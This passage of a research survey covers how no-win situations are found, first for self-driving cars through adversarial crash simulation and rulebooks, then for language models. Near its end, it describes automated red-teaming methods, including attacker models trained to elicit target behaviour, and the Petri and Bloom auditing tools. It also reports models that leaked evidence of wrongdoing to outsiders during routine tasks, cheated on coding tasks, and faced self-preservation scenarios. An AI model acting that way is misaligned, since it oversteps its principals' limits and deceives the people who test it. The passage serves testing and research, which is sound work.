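$$L = \sum_{i}\sum_{t} \delta_t^i \,\lVert y_t^i - \hat{y}_t \rVert^2$$

Here y is the position of vehicle i at time t, and ŷ is the predicted position of the test car. The prediction comes from an imitation of the test car inside the traffic model, because STRIVE has no access to the internals of the real driving software. The weights δ add up to 1 and are largest for the vehicle and moment closest to a collision. If the only two candidates were 3 and 5 metres away, their weights would be 0.88 and 0.12, so the search would concentrate on the nearer one.

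Penalties discourage untypical vectors, large departures from the recording, and crashes between the other vehicles. But the realism check is weakest for the vehicle closest to hitting the test car, even though its behaviour matters most. Its penalty for untypical behaviour can be as little as 1/200 of the penalty on distant vehicles. Rempe and colleagues made it this light because the recordings contain no collisions, so a strict penalty made it hard to cause one.

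After a collision, STRIVE searches for a way the test car could have avoided it. It keeps the other vehicles as close as possible to their paths and adjusts the test car's vector so that the car avoids them and stays on the road. It follows the escape for eight seconds to check that it doesn't lead straight into another crash. If STRIVE finds no escape, it discards the scene.

Rempe and colleagues began with 1,200 recorded scenes and kept fewer than 500 in which a collision looked possible. A simple driving program crashed in 1.2 per cent of these scenes before STRIVE altered them and 27.4 per cent afterwards. STRIVE found an escape from 86.8 per cent of the crashes. The team also tried a search without the traffic prior, the learned model of how traffic moves, using a test car that only replayed its recorded path. In the 139 scenes where both methods caused a crash, STRIVE's attacking cars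 accelerated about half as hard, and escapes were found for 83.5 per cent of its crashes, compared with 73.4 per cent for the other search.

### Keeping the scenes without an escape

The discarded scenes, at most about 18 in the main experiment, are the interesting ones for a no-win search. Testers could save them with the label "no escape found", which is a weaker claim than "no-win".

The solution step starts from the path that crashed and makes 200 small adjustments, so it may never reach a very different manoeuvre. It also favours typical driving, which counts against emergency swerves, and it treats the road edge as an obstacle even when an empty verge would be the best way out. Testers could restart the search from many manoeuvres, including hard braking and sharp swerves, and drop the preference for typical driving. They could also set the search to minimise expected harm to each person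 instead of avoiding every collision.

The solution step uses the other vehicles' future paths, so an escape it finds may depend on hindsight. Testers should label such scenes separately. They should also remove scenes that leave the car no choice, which probably include many of the collisions from behind, the type with the highest share of unsolved scenes in STRIVE. This adaptation is an inference from how STRIVE works, and it would need a wider traffic prior because STRIVE covers only cars and trucks.

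### Whether people would behave that way

*Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares STRIVE's crashes with reconstructions of real ones. In the last four seconds, real drivers braked harder and harder, while STRIVE's attackers mostly kept accelerating and hardly reacted to the danger. Emergency reactions took up 32 per cent of the real crash sequences and 22 per cent of those from the team's own generator, CrashSim, which looks up similar real crashes as a guide. Without the look-up, CrashSim's figure fell to 12 per cent.

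An attacking driver who never brakes can make an escapable scene look like a no-win situation. If an oncoming driver at 15 m/s brakes at 6.5 m/s² for the last second before the collision, the driver travels 3.25 metres less and is going 6.5 m/s slower. That may leave enough room to get past, or turn a serious crash into a minor one. Testers should rerun each scene with drivers who brake when a collision is close. If the dilemma disappears, testers should give a reason why the driver did not brake, such as sleep or illness, and lower their estimate of how often the scene happens. Scenes rebuilt from crash reports, as in *TRACE* (2026), raise fewer of these doubts.

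### How synthetic crashes compare with real ones

Each scene in a collection can be plausible even though the mix of scenes is badly wrong. *Synthetic vs. Real*, by Song, Bensoussan and Mousavi, compared 1,049 simulated collisions with 282 real ones that happened while the car was driving itself and that companies reported to California's motor vehicle department. The simulated collisions came from DeepScenario, a public dataset in which a search made the Apollo driving software crash on a map of San Francisco. The team could extract only five attributes from both sets: weather, lighting, road surface, road condition and type of collision.

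| Share of collisions | Real (%) | Synthetic (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 86.5 | 50.8 |
| Rain | 5.0 | 49.2 |
| Daylight | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| Rear-end | 63.5 | 41.4 |
| Side-swipe | 17.4 | 34.6 |
| Vehicle and pedestrian | 0.4 | 10.1 |

DeepScenario used sun and rain about equally often, which explains the difference in weather. It had no cyclists or roadworks, so it could not produce some of the crashes in the Californian reports.

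The second measure was the distance from each synthetic crash to the nearest real one. To calculate it, Song and colleagues recorded each crash's attributes as a list of ones and zeros, then compressed the lists to six dimensions. The synthetic crashes had only 24 distinct combinations of attributes, and 17 of these exactly matched one of the 40 real combinations. The team judged the two sets similar on this measure.

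That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because two crashes can both be rear-end collisions on a dry road in clear daylight even if one driver braked late and the other accelerated on purpose. The comparison of shares is more useful, because it shows how inaccurate it would be to estimate real crash frequencies from search results. Pedestrian crashes were nearly 30 times as common in the synthetic set as in the real one. That figure is uncertain, since it rests on a single real crash and the Californian reports depend on where and when companies chose to test.

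DeepScenario's lead author told the team about faults in the simulator, including cars that flew into the air after a collision. Testers should reject a scene if the harm in it depends on a fault like this.

### Stronger attackers produce less likely scenes

Giving attackers more freedom produces more scenes with no escape, partly because the attackers can then do things that real drivers seldom do. Rempe and colleagues tested several versions of STRIVE, and three show this effect. The fourth column is the collision rate multiplied by the share of collisions without an escape. A higher score in the fifth column means the attacker's behaviour was less typical according to the traffic prior.

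| Version | Scenes ending in a collision | Collisions with no escape found | All scenes with no escape found | How untypical the attacker was | Attackers that strayed off the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with a light realism penalty on the attacker | 27.4% | 13.2% | 3.6% | 556 | 13.3% |
| Full realism penalty on every vehicle | 30.5% | 23.9% | 7.3% | 110 | 14.2% |
| Full penalty, with every vehicle attacking at once | 45.9% | 41.9% | 19.2% | 231 | 26.4% |

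The only change between the last two versions was to let every vehicle attack. Scenes without an escape became more than twice as common, but the attackers behaved less typically and left the road more often. Rempe and colleagues warn that the behaviour scores come from different sets of collisions, so small differences mean little.

The first two rows are more encouraging because holding attackers to the same standard as everyone else made them far more typical without reducing collisions, although that version could also depart further from the recording. It looks like a better starting point for a no-win search than the standard version.

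Nie and colleagues built a generator with an adjustable setting for aggression. As they raised it from 0 to 0.5 and then 1, the share of scenes in which the attacker hit a car replaying its recorded path rose from 16 to 50 to 76 per cent. The penalty for unrealistic behaviour rose from 0.33 to 0.48 and then to 1.43. The first increase tripled the collisions with little loss of realism, while the second reduced realism much more. An older generator, CAT, caused collisions in 95 per cent of scenes with a penalty of 8.94, so better methods can reduce the conflict between attack strength and realism. But no single setting will suit every purpose, so testers should record how likely each case they keep is.

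### Attaching a likelihood to each case

A traffic prior alone cannot show how likely a found situation is. nuScenes contains 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each, about five and a half hours of driving, which is far too little to show how often something happens in a million miles. Any exact path is also very unlikely, even an ordinary one. If a driver makes ten moves in a row, each with a 5 per cent chance, the whole sequence has a chance of about 1 in 10 trillion. Testers therefore need the combined chance of all the paths that would create the same conflict.

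A rougher method is to multiply two estimates:

$$\text{cases per mile} = r \times p$$

Here r is how often the triggering event happens per mile, and p is the chance that the surroundings then leave no good option. Suppose, with invented figures, that an oncoming driver drifts into the car's lane once every 10 million miles, and that in one of every hundred such events, other traffic blocks the oncoming lane and the pavement on the right is crowded. The case would arise once in a billion miles, or about 3,000 times in the three trillion miles that Americans drive each year.

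If each estimate could be three times too high or too low, the true figure could be from about 330 to 27,000 a year. That range is wide, but it still separates this case from one that would happen once in a thousand years. Crash records and traffic recordings can narrow the range. If n miles of recordings contain no such drift, testers can be 95 per cent confident that it happens less than about 3/n times per mile.

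### Where the simulator differs from the road

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) maps 235 studies of the differences between simulated and real tests. Simulated tests can miss failures that would happen on the road, or produce failures that would not. In a no-win search, the second kind of error can produce an apparent dilemma that has a way out in real life. Of the studies, 105 dealt with sensors, 37 with how the vehicle moves, and only 12 with the realism of pedestrians and other vulnerable road users. The classification does not include injury models, although a test for dilemmas depends on them.

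In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) repeated simulated cases on a test track, where a real automated car turned right as a dummy pedestrian hesitated in the road. Of the cases that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5 per cent were also unsafe on the track, and 93.3 per cent of the safe cases were also safe there. The dummy couldn't jump out of the way, so the experiment did not test how a person would react.

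In a simulator, sensors may be a bigger source of error than the vehicle's movement. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) found this with a small model car that drove round indoor tracks, both in simulation and in reality. Tyres probably matter more for a full-size car braking at its limit. Engineers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) said that a simulator can be good enough to test a car's planning but not its sensors.

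Small errors matter most when a car can only just stop. Suppose a car is travelling at 13 m/s (about 29 mph) when a pedestrian steps out 14 metres ahead. On the real road, it can brake at 6.5 m/s² and stop with a metre to spare.

| What the simulator assumes | Distance needed to stop | Speed on reaching the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| The correct values | 13.0 m | stops in time |
| 10% less grip | 14.4 m | 2.3 m/s |
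| Sensors 0.2 seconds slower | 15.6 m | 4.6 m/s |
| Both errors | 17.0 m | 6.0 m/s |

The impact speed rises quickly because a braking car loses most of its speed near the end of its stopping distance. At this braking rate, it is still moving at 3.6 m/s (8 mph) one metre before it stops.

The pedestrian's reaction can matter just as much. In the second row, the car takes 1.8 seconds to reach her. If she keeps walking at 1.5 m/s, she covers 2.7 metres and may be clear of the car, but if the simulator makes her freeze, the car hits her. An error in the injury model can also create a dilemma without changing anybody's movements. With a threshold of 5 per cent, an option with a true risk of 4 per cent is acceptable, but an estimate of 6 per cent would rule it out.

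Testers should repeat each case with different values for grip, delay, reactions and injury risk, within the ranges measured on real roads, and record how often it remains no-win.

### A checklist for accepting a case

None of the studies above provides a full acceptance test, but together they suggest six requirements:

1. Everything in the scene moves within physical limits, and the harm does not depend on a simulator fault.
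2. The scene starts in ordinary traffic, the danger has a known cause, and people react as real people do.
3. Several different searches, using only what the car could have known, have found no good option.
4. At least two options remain, and they put different people at risk.
5. The case usually remains no-win when testers vary the simulator's assumptions.
6. The case has a likelihood range, and even the low end is above a minimum set in advance.

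The table applies these to two invented scenes. In the first, the oncoming driver from the earlier example looks down at a phone and drifts across the centre line. The car can brake in its lane, with a 12 per cent chance of seriously injuring its passenger, or mount the pavement, with a 40 per cent chance of seriously injuring a pedestrian. In the second, a car on a motorway has one vehicle braking hard in front and one on each side steering into it, and none of them reacts to the coming crash. The minimum likelihood is ten cases a year.

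| Requirement | Drifting driver | Three vehicles closing in |
|---|---|---|
| Physically possible | Yes | Yes |
| Realistic behaviour | Yes, a distracted driver who brakes late | No, three drivers attack at once and nobody reacts |
| No good option found | Yes, at both 20 and 30 mph | Only while all three keep attacking |
| A choice between people | Yes, passenger or pedestrian | Unclear, the car is hit whatever it does |
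| Stable under other assumptions | Yes, in 92 of 100 reruns | No, a gap opens if one driver brakes |
| Likelihood | 330 to 27,000 a year | About once in 33,000 years |
| Decision | Accept | Reject |

The last estimate assumes that one driver makes such a mistake every 10 million miles and that each of the other two has a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing the same at that moment. It also assumes that the three mistakes are independent. If black ice made all three drivers lose control at once, the scene would be much more likely, and testers could reconsider it with the ice included.

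Acceptance means only that a case is realistic enough to consider. The principles from Ford and Stanford would already require the car in the first scene to stay off the pavement, so people may not need to debate that case.

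## How to find situations in which driving rules conflict

A car is waiting at a red light in a single lane when an ambulance comes up behind it with its siren on. If the car stays, it blocks the ambulance. It can get out of the way only by crossing the stop line on red or by mounting the pavement. The junction and the pavement are empty, so the situation would pass a physical feasibility test, but every option breaks a rule. If all three rules are important, this is a no-win situation even though the car can avoid a crash.

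Most conflicts between rules are easier to resolve than this one. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) describes a pedestrian who walks into the car's lane. The car can't avoid the pedestrian, stay in its lane and keep above the minimum speed all at once, but it should obviously slow down or change lanes.

*ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples from real roads. In one, a scooter rider in a bike lane fell into the road in front of a Waymo car, which swerved into the lane on its left and nearly crossed into oncoming traffic. In the other, a Tesla drove into the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle. Chang and colleagues interpret the first as putting collision avoidance ahead of lane-keeping, and the second as putting passengers' comfort ahead of staying on the correct side of the road. Neither looks like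 a no-win situation. Changing lanes to avoid a person is a good option if the other lane is clear, and the Tesla could presumably have driven slowly through the puddle.

To distinguish cases like these from the ambulance case, testers need to know which rules are important and which take priority over others.

### How a rulebook ranks rules

A rulebook is a set of driving rules with a priority order. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) introduced the idea in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, which describes work at the self-driving company nuTonomy. Each rule scores a path zero if the path complies, and higher the more the path breaks the rule. For a limit of 45 km/h, the score could be the number of seconds the car spends above that speed. A car that has to speed would then do so as briefly as possible.

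The priority order is a preorder, which means that every rule is at least as important as itself, and that if A is at least as important as B, and B as C, then A is at least as important as C. A preorder doesn't have to cover every pair. Two rules can therefore be related in three ways, for which Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, gives examples:

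| Relation | Example |
|---|---|
| One rule outranks the other | Avoiding collisions outranks using turn signals correctly |
| The rules are equal | Staying on the drivable area, and respecting the lane's direction |
| The rules are unranked | The safety of property, and the safety of animals |

The order of the rules then determines which paths are better. If r(x) is the score of path x under rule r, path x is at least as good as path y when

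$$\text{for every } r \text{ with } r(x) > r(y), \text{ there is a higher-ranked } r' \text{ with } r'(x) < r'(y)$$

In other words, a path may break one rule more than its rival does only if it breaks some more important rule less.

Censi and colleagues apply this to a car with an obstacle in its lane and four possible paths:

| Path | Blocked by the obstacle | Too close to the obstacle | Crosses the lane boundary | Length |
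|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | Yes | Yes | No | Shortest |
| b | No | Yes | No | Second shortest |
| c | No | No | Yes | Second longest |
| d | No | No | Yes | Longest |

Getting past the obstacle has the highest priority and a short path the lowest. The rules about clearance and lane keeping come in between, and neither has priority over the other. Path a is the worst because it is blocked, and c is better than d because it is shorter. But b and c cannot be compared, since b breaks the clearance rule and c breaks the lane rule. Path c would be the best if clearance outranked lane keeping, and b would be the best if the order were reversed.

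### What people have to decide

Censi and colleagues deliberately leave some pairs of rules unranked so that manufacturers can settle details that nobody else cares about. But a car has to do something when those rules conflict, and developers at nuTonomy filled the gaps until the software had a complete order. This is harmless when the choice is between two kinds of comfort, but an engineer who chooses between blocking an ambulance and driving on the pavement has made a moral decision, possibly without noticing. Censi and colleagues think regulation, not engineers, should set the priorities that affect safety and liability, after an informed public debate.

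That debate could not cover every pair of rules. nuTonomy's software had about 15 rules, and the team estimated that fully covering Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals. Two hundred rules make 19,900 pairs. Many of these pairs will never conflict on a real road, and a search could show which ones do.

When people decide which of two conflicting rules matters more, their answer can be added to the rulebook as one new priority. Censi and colleagues prove that adding a priority never reverses a strict preference that the rulebook already implied. The new priority also applies wherever the same two rules conflict, which partly answers Goodall's worry that adding a rule for every freak accident is futile.

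A single priority can change what a car does in a crash. In one of the nuTonomy experiments, the car was travelling at 9.5 m/s when two vehicles appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, moving slowly towards it. When all collisions counted equally, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, because the longer path gave the car more room to slow down. When the planner gave priority to avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault, it kept the car in its lane, and the car hit the vehicle coming the wrong way. The team had limited braking to 3.5 m/s². At 6.5 m/s², the car would have stopped in time, so the example shows how priorities work but isn't a true dilemma.

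When people record a judgment as a priority, they can commit themselves to more than they meant. Suppose they consider the earlier choice between braking towards a pedestrian and swerving into a wall, and decide that protecting pedestrians outranks protecting passengers. A strict priority would also make the car swerve if braking gave the pedestrian a 6 per cent risk of serious injury and swerving gave the passenger a 90 per cent risk.

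Wongpiromsarn's version of the rulebook reduces this problem by ignoring risks that people consider acceptable:

$$r_{\text{risk}} = \max\{\rho - \gamma,\; 0\}$$

Here ρ is the estimated risk of breaking the rule and γ is the acceptable level. With γ at 5 per cent, a 4 per cent risk to the pedestrian would no longer justify any risk to the passenger, but a 6 per cent risk still would. Before adopting a priority, testers should therefore show people what it implies when the numbers are very different. They should also check for indirect effects. If A outranks B and C outranks D, then ranking B above C also puts A above D, even if nobody has considered that pair.

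When two rules have equal rank, developers also have to choose weights for combining the two violation scores, because the ranking doesn't specify how to trade one violation off against the other. In another nuTonomy experiment, changing one such weight changed where the car moved into the turning lane.

### Nineteen rules in ScenicRules

Chang and colleagues collected 19 objectives from earlier work and wrote each as a small program that calculates a violation score. The objectives cover collisions, safe distances, staying on the road and in lane, speed, progress and comfort. The score for hitting another vehicle is the kinetic energy that both vehicles lose. The score for speeding is the square of the most the vehicle exceeds the limit by, so 6 m/s over the limit scores four times as much as 3 m/s over.

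Nineteen rules can be ordered in more than 10^35 ways, so Chang and colleagues sort the rules into seven groups and rank the groups. The order can change with the circumstances. For example, an ambulance on duty may put progress ahead of staying on the correct side of the road, and a car with weak brakes may give more priority to keeping its distance.

To summarise a whole drive, they use an error value:

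$$E = \sum_{r \text{ broken}} 2^{m_r}$$

Here m_r is the number of rules that rank below rule r. The paper's example has four rules. The rule about collisions ranks highest, one rule ranks below it, and the other two share the lowest rank, so the weights are 8, 4, 1 and 1. A car that has a collision and also passes too close to a vehicle on its right scores 8 + 1 = 9. A car that breaks every rule except the one about collisions scores 6. Breaking a rule therefore always adds a larger penalty than breaking every rule ranked below it.

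The error value is a poor guide to dilemmas. It depends on which rules the car broke, not how badly, so a scraped bumper raises it as much as a crash at 60 mph. It also implies a ranking between rules that nobody has ranked against each other. If one such rule has three others below it and the second has none, their weights are 8 and 1, so breaking the first gives a higher error value even though nobody has decided that it is worse.

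### Whether the rules match people's preferences

Chang and colleagues tested their rulebook on the Reasonable Crowd, a dataset in which people compared pairs of possible paths in 92 driving scenarios. The rulebook matched the crowd's preference on 80.9 per cent of pairs, and two statistical models trained on the data matched it on 82.3 and 79.1 per cent. The typical person in the dataset agreed with the crowd only about 84 per cent of the time, which left little room to do better.

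Choosing a separate order of groups for each scenario raised agreement to 86 per cent. The team appears to have measured this on the same judgments it used to choose the orders, so the gain may be smaller in new scenarios. In one scenario where the order changed, several pedestrians walked close to the car, and the original rulebook favoured changing lanes to keep a safe distance. Most people wanted the car to hold its course, and Chang and colleagues suggest this was because the pedestrians had caused the problem. The Ford and Stanford principles also depend on who caused a conflict, which a rule about distance alone leaves out.

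The wording of the rules also mattered. The original rule required the whole car to stay on the correct side of the road. When the team required only the car's centre to stay there, the rulebook's ranking changed for 69 pairs, and its agreement with people fell by two percentage points. A change like this could create or remove a conflict, so testers should repeat a search with any reasonable alternative wording.

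### Searching for broken rules

Falsification is a search for a run in which a system breaks its specification. Chang and colleagues describe their scenes in Scenic, a programming language that lets a tester give a range, such as a speed between 7 and 10 m/s, instead of an exact value. The search program varies the values within these ranges and uses the error value as its score.

The benchmark has 200 ordinary scenes and 27 near-accidents based on collision reports from California's motor vehicle department. The team reduced each report to a paragraph and had a language model turn it into a Scenic program, usually with small corrections by hand. They ran each scene 30 times with a rule-based driver that followed a given path and 30 times with a driver trained by reinforcement learning.

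| Scenes | Driver | Runs that broke a rule | Average error (0 to 1) | Different combinations of broken rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, vehicles only | Rule-based | 76.6% | 0.127 | 168 |
| Ordinary, vehicles only | Trained | 96.9% | 0.134 | 205 |
| Ordinary, with a pedestrian | Rule-based | 86.4% | 0.124 | 291 |
| Ordinary, with a pedestrian | Trained | 97.7% | 0.161 | 350 |
| Near-accident, vehicles only | Rule-based | 99.3% | 0.470 | 144 |
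| Near-accident, vehicles only | Trained | 96.5% | 0.252 | 100 |
| Near-accident, with pedestrians or cyclists | Rule-based | 98.0% | 0.265 | 32 |
| Near-accident, with pedestrians or cyclists | Trained | 92.7% | 0.105 | 40 |

These percentages are weak evidence of how often rules truly conflict, because they include violations of minor rules, such as keeping to the middle of the lane, and Chang and colleagues did not test whether a better driver could have kept every rule. In the near-accidents, the trained driver's average error was at most about half the rule-based driver's, which suggests that many of the violations were avoidable.

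A car is going straight through a junction while an oncoming vehicle turns across its path. In one run of this scene, the car fails to give way and they collide. In the other, it swerves, avoids the collision and ends up off the road. These two runs don't show that the rules conflict, because a car that had braked early enough might have kept all of them.

Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2022) built *LawBreaker* to search for different ways of breaking traffic laws. A user writes a law as a logical formula, and the program works out the ways of violating it. At a yellow light, a car can break the law by driving on when it should stop, or by hesitating at the line until the light turns red. An evolutionary search then looks for scenes that produce each violation. Sun and colleagues tested Baidu's Apollo software on 24 Chinese traffic laws. Apollo broke 14 of them, and 173 of the test cases led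 to accidents.

LawBreaker is useful for finding faults in driving software, but it doesn't check whether the car had a lawful option. Sun and colleagues' formula for yellow lights requires a car to stop if it is up to 3.5 metres short of the line. At 30 km/h, a car braking at 6.5 metres per second squared needs 5.3 metres to stop, so it can't stop before the line if the light turns yellow when the car is 3 metres away. This conflict can be resolved without public debate, because the formula should simply allow a car to continue when it is too close to stop.

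### Telling a true conflict from a planner's mistake

A minimum-violation planner searches for the path that breaks the rules least, putting higher-priority rules first. Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues (2021) describe one in *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*. The planner first looks for a path that keeps every rule. If it finds none, it relaxes the lowest-priority rules and tries again, then moves on to the next lowest. With three priority levels, it tries at most eight combinations of kept and relaxed levels.

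The same planner can evaluate a path proposed by a person or another program. In one test, a parked vehicle partly blocked the car's lane, another vehicle was moving in the next lane, and a pedestrian stood nearby. The required safe distances grew with speed, so the planner could not find a path that kept all of these distances and stayed above the minimum speed. Its best path broke only the minimum-speed rule, with a violation score of 0.539 on a scale from 0 to 1. A hand-drawn path broke the same rule with a score of 0.682, so it failed. About 0.54 of that score came from the conflict between the rules, and the remaining 0.14 was avoidable.

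In a search for dilemmas, testers could use such a planner to sort scenes into three kinds:

1. If some path keeps all the important rules, any important violation was the driving software's mistake.
2. If no path does, but the existing priorities pick out a best one, the situation is no-win and the rulebook already settles it.
3. If no path does, and at least two of the best paths cannot be compared, the scene is a dilemma that people need to discuss.

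Xiao and colleagues' planner can't identify the third kind by itself, because it requires every pair of rules to be either ranked or equal. Testers could instead run it once for each way of ranking the open pairs. If the best path changes between runs, the missing priority matters in that scene. Ten independent open pairs would need 1,024 runs, so testers should include only the pairs that the scene involves. This method would still miss compromises, such as crossing the line slightly and passing the obstacle a little too closely, because a strict ranking always favours one rule.

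Newer planners are faster but also need a complete order of the rules. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, round each rule's violation to a whole-number level and pack the levels into one binary number, with the most important rule first. With three rules and levels from 0 to 3, violations of 0, 2 and 3 become 00 10 11, or 11 in decimal. Violations of 1, 0 and 0 become 01 00 00, or 16. The first path is better because its number is lower. A rulebook can also produce paths that are incomparable, which Halder and colleagues treat as a difficulty because the planner has to pick one, but these are the paths that a search for dilemmas would be meant to find. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) describes another recent planner built around rulebooks.

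Xiao and colleagues' planner can miss a lawful path. It surrounds each vehicle with discs slightly larger than the space the vehicle needs, so it could reject a narrow but usable gap. Their main version also knows in advance how everyone else will move. When they limited the car's view to 20 metres in a similar scene, its score for breaking the minimum-speed rule rose from 0.44 to 0.62. The limited version is the fairer test because it doesn't rely on that advance knowledge.

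The rulebook may be incomplete. In a third scene, the planner stopped the vehicle behind a parked car and kept it there, because the lane-keeping rule outranked the minimum-speed rule and no rule required the vehicle to reach its destination. Xiao and colleagues suggest adding such a rule.

### A score for rule conflicts

The reversed search described earlier measures injuries, so it needs a different score for rule conflicts. One possibility, which is a proposal and not a tested method, is

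$$B(x) = \min_{a}\;\max_{r \in K}\; \frac{v_r(x,a)}{\tau_r}$$

K is the set of important rules, v_r(x,a) is how far path a breaks rule r in scene x, and τ_r is the largest violation of that rule that people would tolerate. Dividing by τ_r puts violations measured in seconds, metres and other units on a common scale. If B is above 1, every path breaks at least one important rule by more than people would tolerate.

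The table applies this to the car in front of the ambulance. The figures are invented, and the light will stay red for another 20 seconds.

| Option | Delay to the ambulance (limit 5 s) | Distance past the stop line (limit 0.5 m) | Distance onto the pavement (limit 0.5 m) | Largest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 20 s | 0 m | 0 m | 4 |
| Cross the stop line | 0 s | 3 m | 0 m | 6 |
| Mount the pavement | 0 s | 0 m | 1 m | 2 |

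B, the smallest of the three ratios, is 2, so the situation is no-win. The ratios depend on the limits, not on which rule matters more, so this doesn't make mounting the pavement the right choice. If the light were going to change in four seconds, staying would have a ratio of 0.8 and the situation would no longer be no-win.

Suppose the rulebook already ranks letting an ambulance through above stopping at a red light and keeping off the pavement. Staying put is then the worst option, and people only have to decide whether the car should cross the stop line or mount the pavement. If they choose crossing the stop line, they add a priority that ranks keeping off the pavement above stopping at a red light. This would not send cars into busy junctions, provided that avoiding collisions still outranks all three rules.

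## How to search for dilemmas facing language models

A language model's rules can conflict, just as driving rules can. Suppose its model specification requires it to assume that users mean well and also to withhold information that could cause serious harm. A stranger then asks for technical details that a researcher would need but a poisoner could also use. The model may break the rule about harm by answering, or the rule about assuming good intentions by refusing.

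Another language model can write thousands of text scenarios in a day, so they are easier to produce than simulated traffic. But they are harder to check, because the text rarely specifies which actions are possible or what each would lead to.

### Automated red-teaming

*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) splits automated red-teaming into two steps. First, a model generates a varied list of things a tester might try to make the target do, each with a criterion for success. One harmless example is to get the target to recommend daily exercise. Second, the researchers use reinforcement learning to train another model to write inputs that achieve these goals. A judge model is given the target's reply and a yes-or-no question based on the criterion, and the probability it assigns to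 "yes" is part of the reward. A model trained only on success tends to repeat one input that works, so the researchers added a reward for inputs that differ from earlier attempts.

In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA (2026) trained a red-teaming model using goals written in plain language. A model turns each goal into specific examples and a scoring rubric, so the researchers don't need a ready-made detector for that kind of failure during training. The trained red-teaming model also did better than the untrained one on goals left out of its training. This approach would help in a search for dilemmas, because there is no standard detector for situations where every possible reply breaks an important rule.

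Auditing agents can test a model over a whole conversation. Anthropic released one called Petri in October 2025. A researcher writes a short instruction describing a situation to test. An auditor model then plans the test, plays the users, makes up the results of any tools the target model uses, and adapts to what the target does. A judge model scores the transcripts, and people read the most worrying ones. Anthropic's first trial used 111 instructions on 14 models.

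A related tool, Bloom, turns a definition of a single behaviour into a set of scenarios, which researchers can keep fixed and reuse on different models. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), researchers asked Bloom for 40 scenarios about self-preservation and got 36 valid ones. Petri's third version includes Bloom. Anthropic announced that version in 2026, when it handed Petri to the non-profit Meridian Labs.

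Some of Petri's tests come close to dilemmas. In one group, the model being tested works as an agent in a fictional organisation and finds evidence of wrongdoing during a routine task, such as summarising documents. Reporting the wrongdoing to outsiders might prevent serious harm, but the model may have misunderstood the evidence and could leak private information. Models reported less often when their instructions gave them less freedom to act or when the organisation's leaders were not involved in the wrongdoing. Some models also tried to report a company for putting sugar in candy, but that version isn't a dilemma because the model could have just finished its task.

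An auditor's findings also depend on how researchers set it up. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used Petri to look for cheating on coding tasks, with four pairings of auditor and target. Giving the auditor records of the target's behaviour on a related benchmark raised the cheating score in all four, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1 on a ten-point scale. Giving it the benchmark's abstract without the records produced most of that increase. The number of dilemmas an auditor finds is therefore a poor guide to how often a model will face them.

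None of these tools searches directly for no-win situations. As in the reversed search for driving, that would require basing the score on the best reply anyone could find instead of the target's own reply.

### A large search for conflicts between values

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for value conflicts instead of failures. They started with 3,307 values, such as "diplomatic cooperation", that earlier researchers had identified in real conversations with Anthropic's Claude models. They randomly sampled 150,000 of the about 5.5 million possible pairs. For each pair, a language model wrote a user's question that would require a trade-off between the two values.

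The team used three models to write the questions because each tended to produce different topics and styles. It then had each question rewritten twice, once to lean strongly towards each value. This tripled the number of questions, and over 410,000 remained after the team removed refusals and incomplete results.

In one scenario, a user has a board meeting in 30 minutes and wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve the company's IT costs. The two conflicting values are task adherence and business optimization. This is probably not a no-win situation, because a persuasive paragraph without the guarantee would serve the user well enough.

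To find the harder cases, Zhang and colleagues collected answers from twelve models: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. For each question, Claude 4 Opus described seven possible strategies for each value, from strongly opposing it (0) to strongly favouring it (6). It then matched every answer to the nearest strategy on both scales. The disagreement among a set of models M on question x is

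$$D(x,M) = \max_{v \in \{v_1,v_2\}} \mathrm{STD}\big(\{r_i^v\}_{i \in M}\big)$$

Here r is model i's score for value v, and STD is the standard deviation. If three of five models score 5 for the first value and two score 1, the standard deviation is about 2.0. If their scores for the second value are nearly equal, D is still about 2.0, because the formula uses the larger of the two standard deviations.

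The team counted a D of 1.5 or more as high disagreement, which requires at least two models to be three points apart. With twelve models, a single unusual answer seldom produces such a score. If eleven agree exactly, the twelfth has to be at the opposite end of the scale for D to reach 1.5.

Many of the questions were near-copies. To remove them, Zhang and colleagues used embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. A program multiplied each question's disagreement score by its distance from the nearest question already selected, picked the question with the highest result, and repeated this until the highest result fell below 0.8. A question with a disagreement score of 2 therefore had to be at least 0.4 away from every question already selected.

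The team's example of two cases at a distance of 0.4 is a pair of parents who each ask whether to take a start-up job with 70- to 80-hour weeks. One has a 12-year-old daughter and the other a 4-year-old. These probably count as the same case in a search for dilemmas, so testers would also need to compare who would be worse off under each option.

After this step, 43,960 questions had high disagreement among all twelve models, and 26,295 had it among the five OpenAI models.

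### How often all five models broke their own specification

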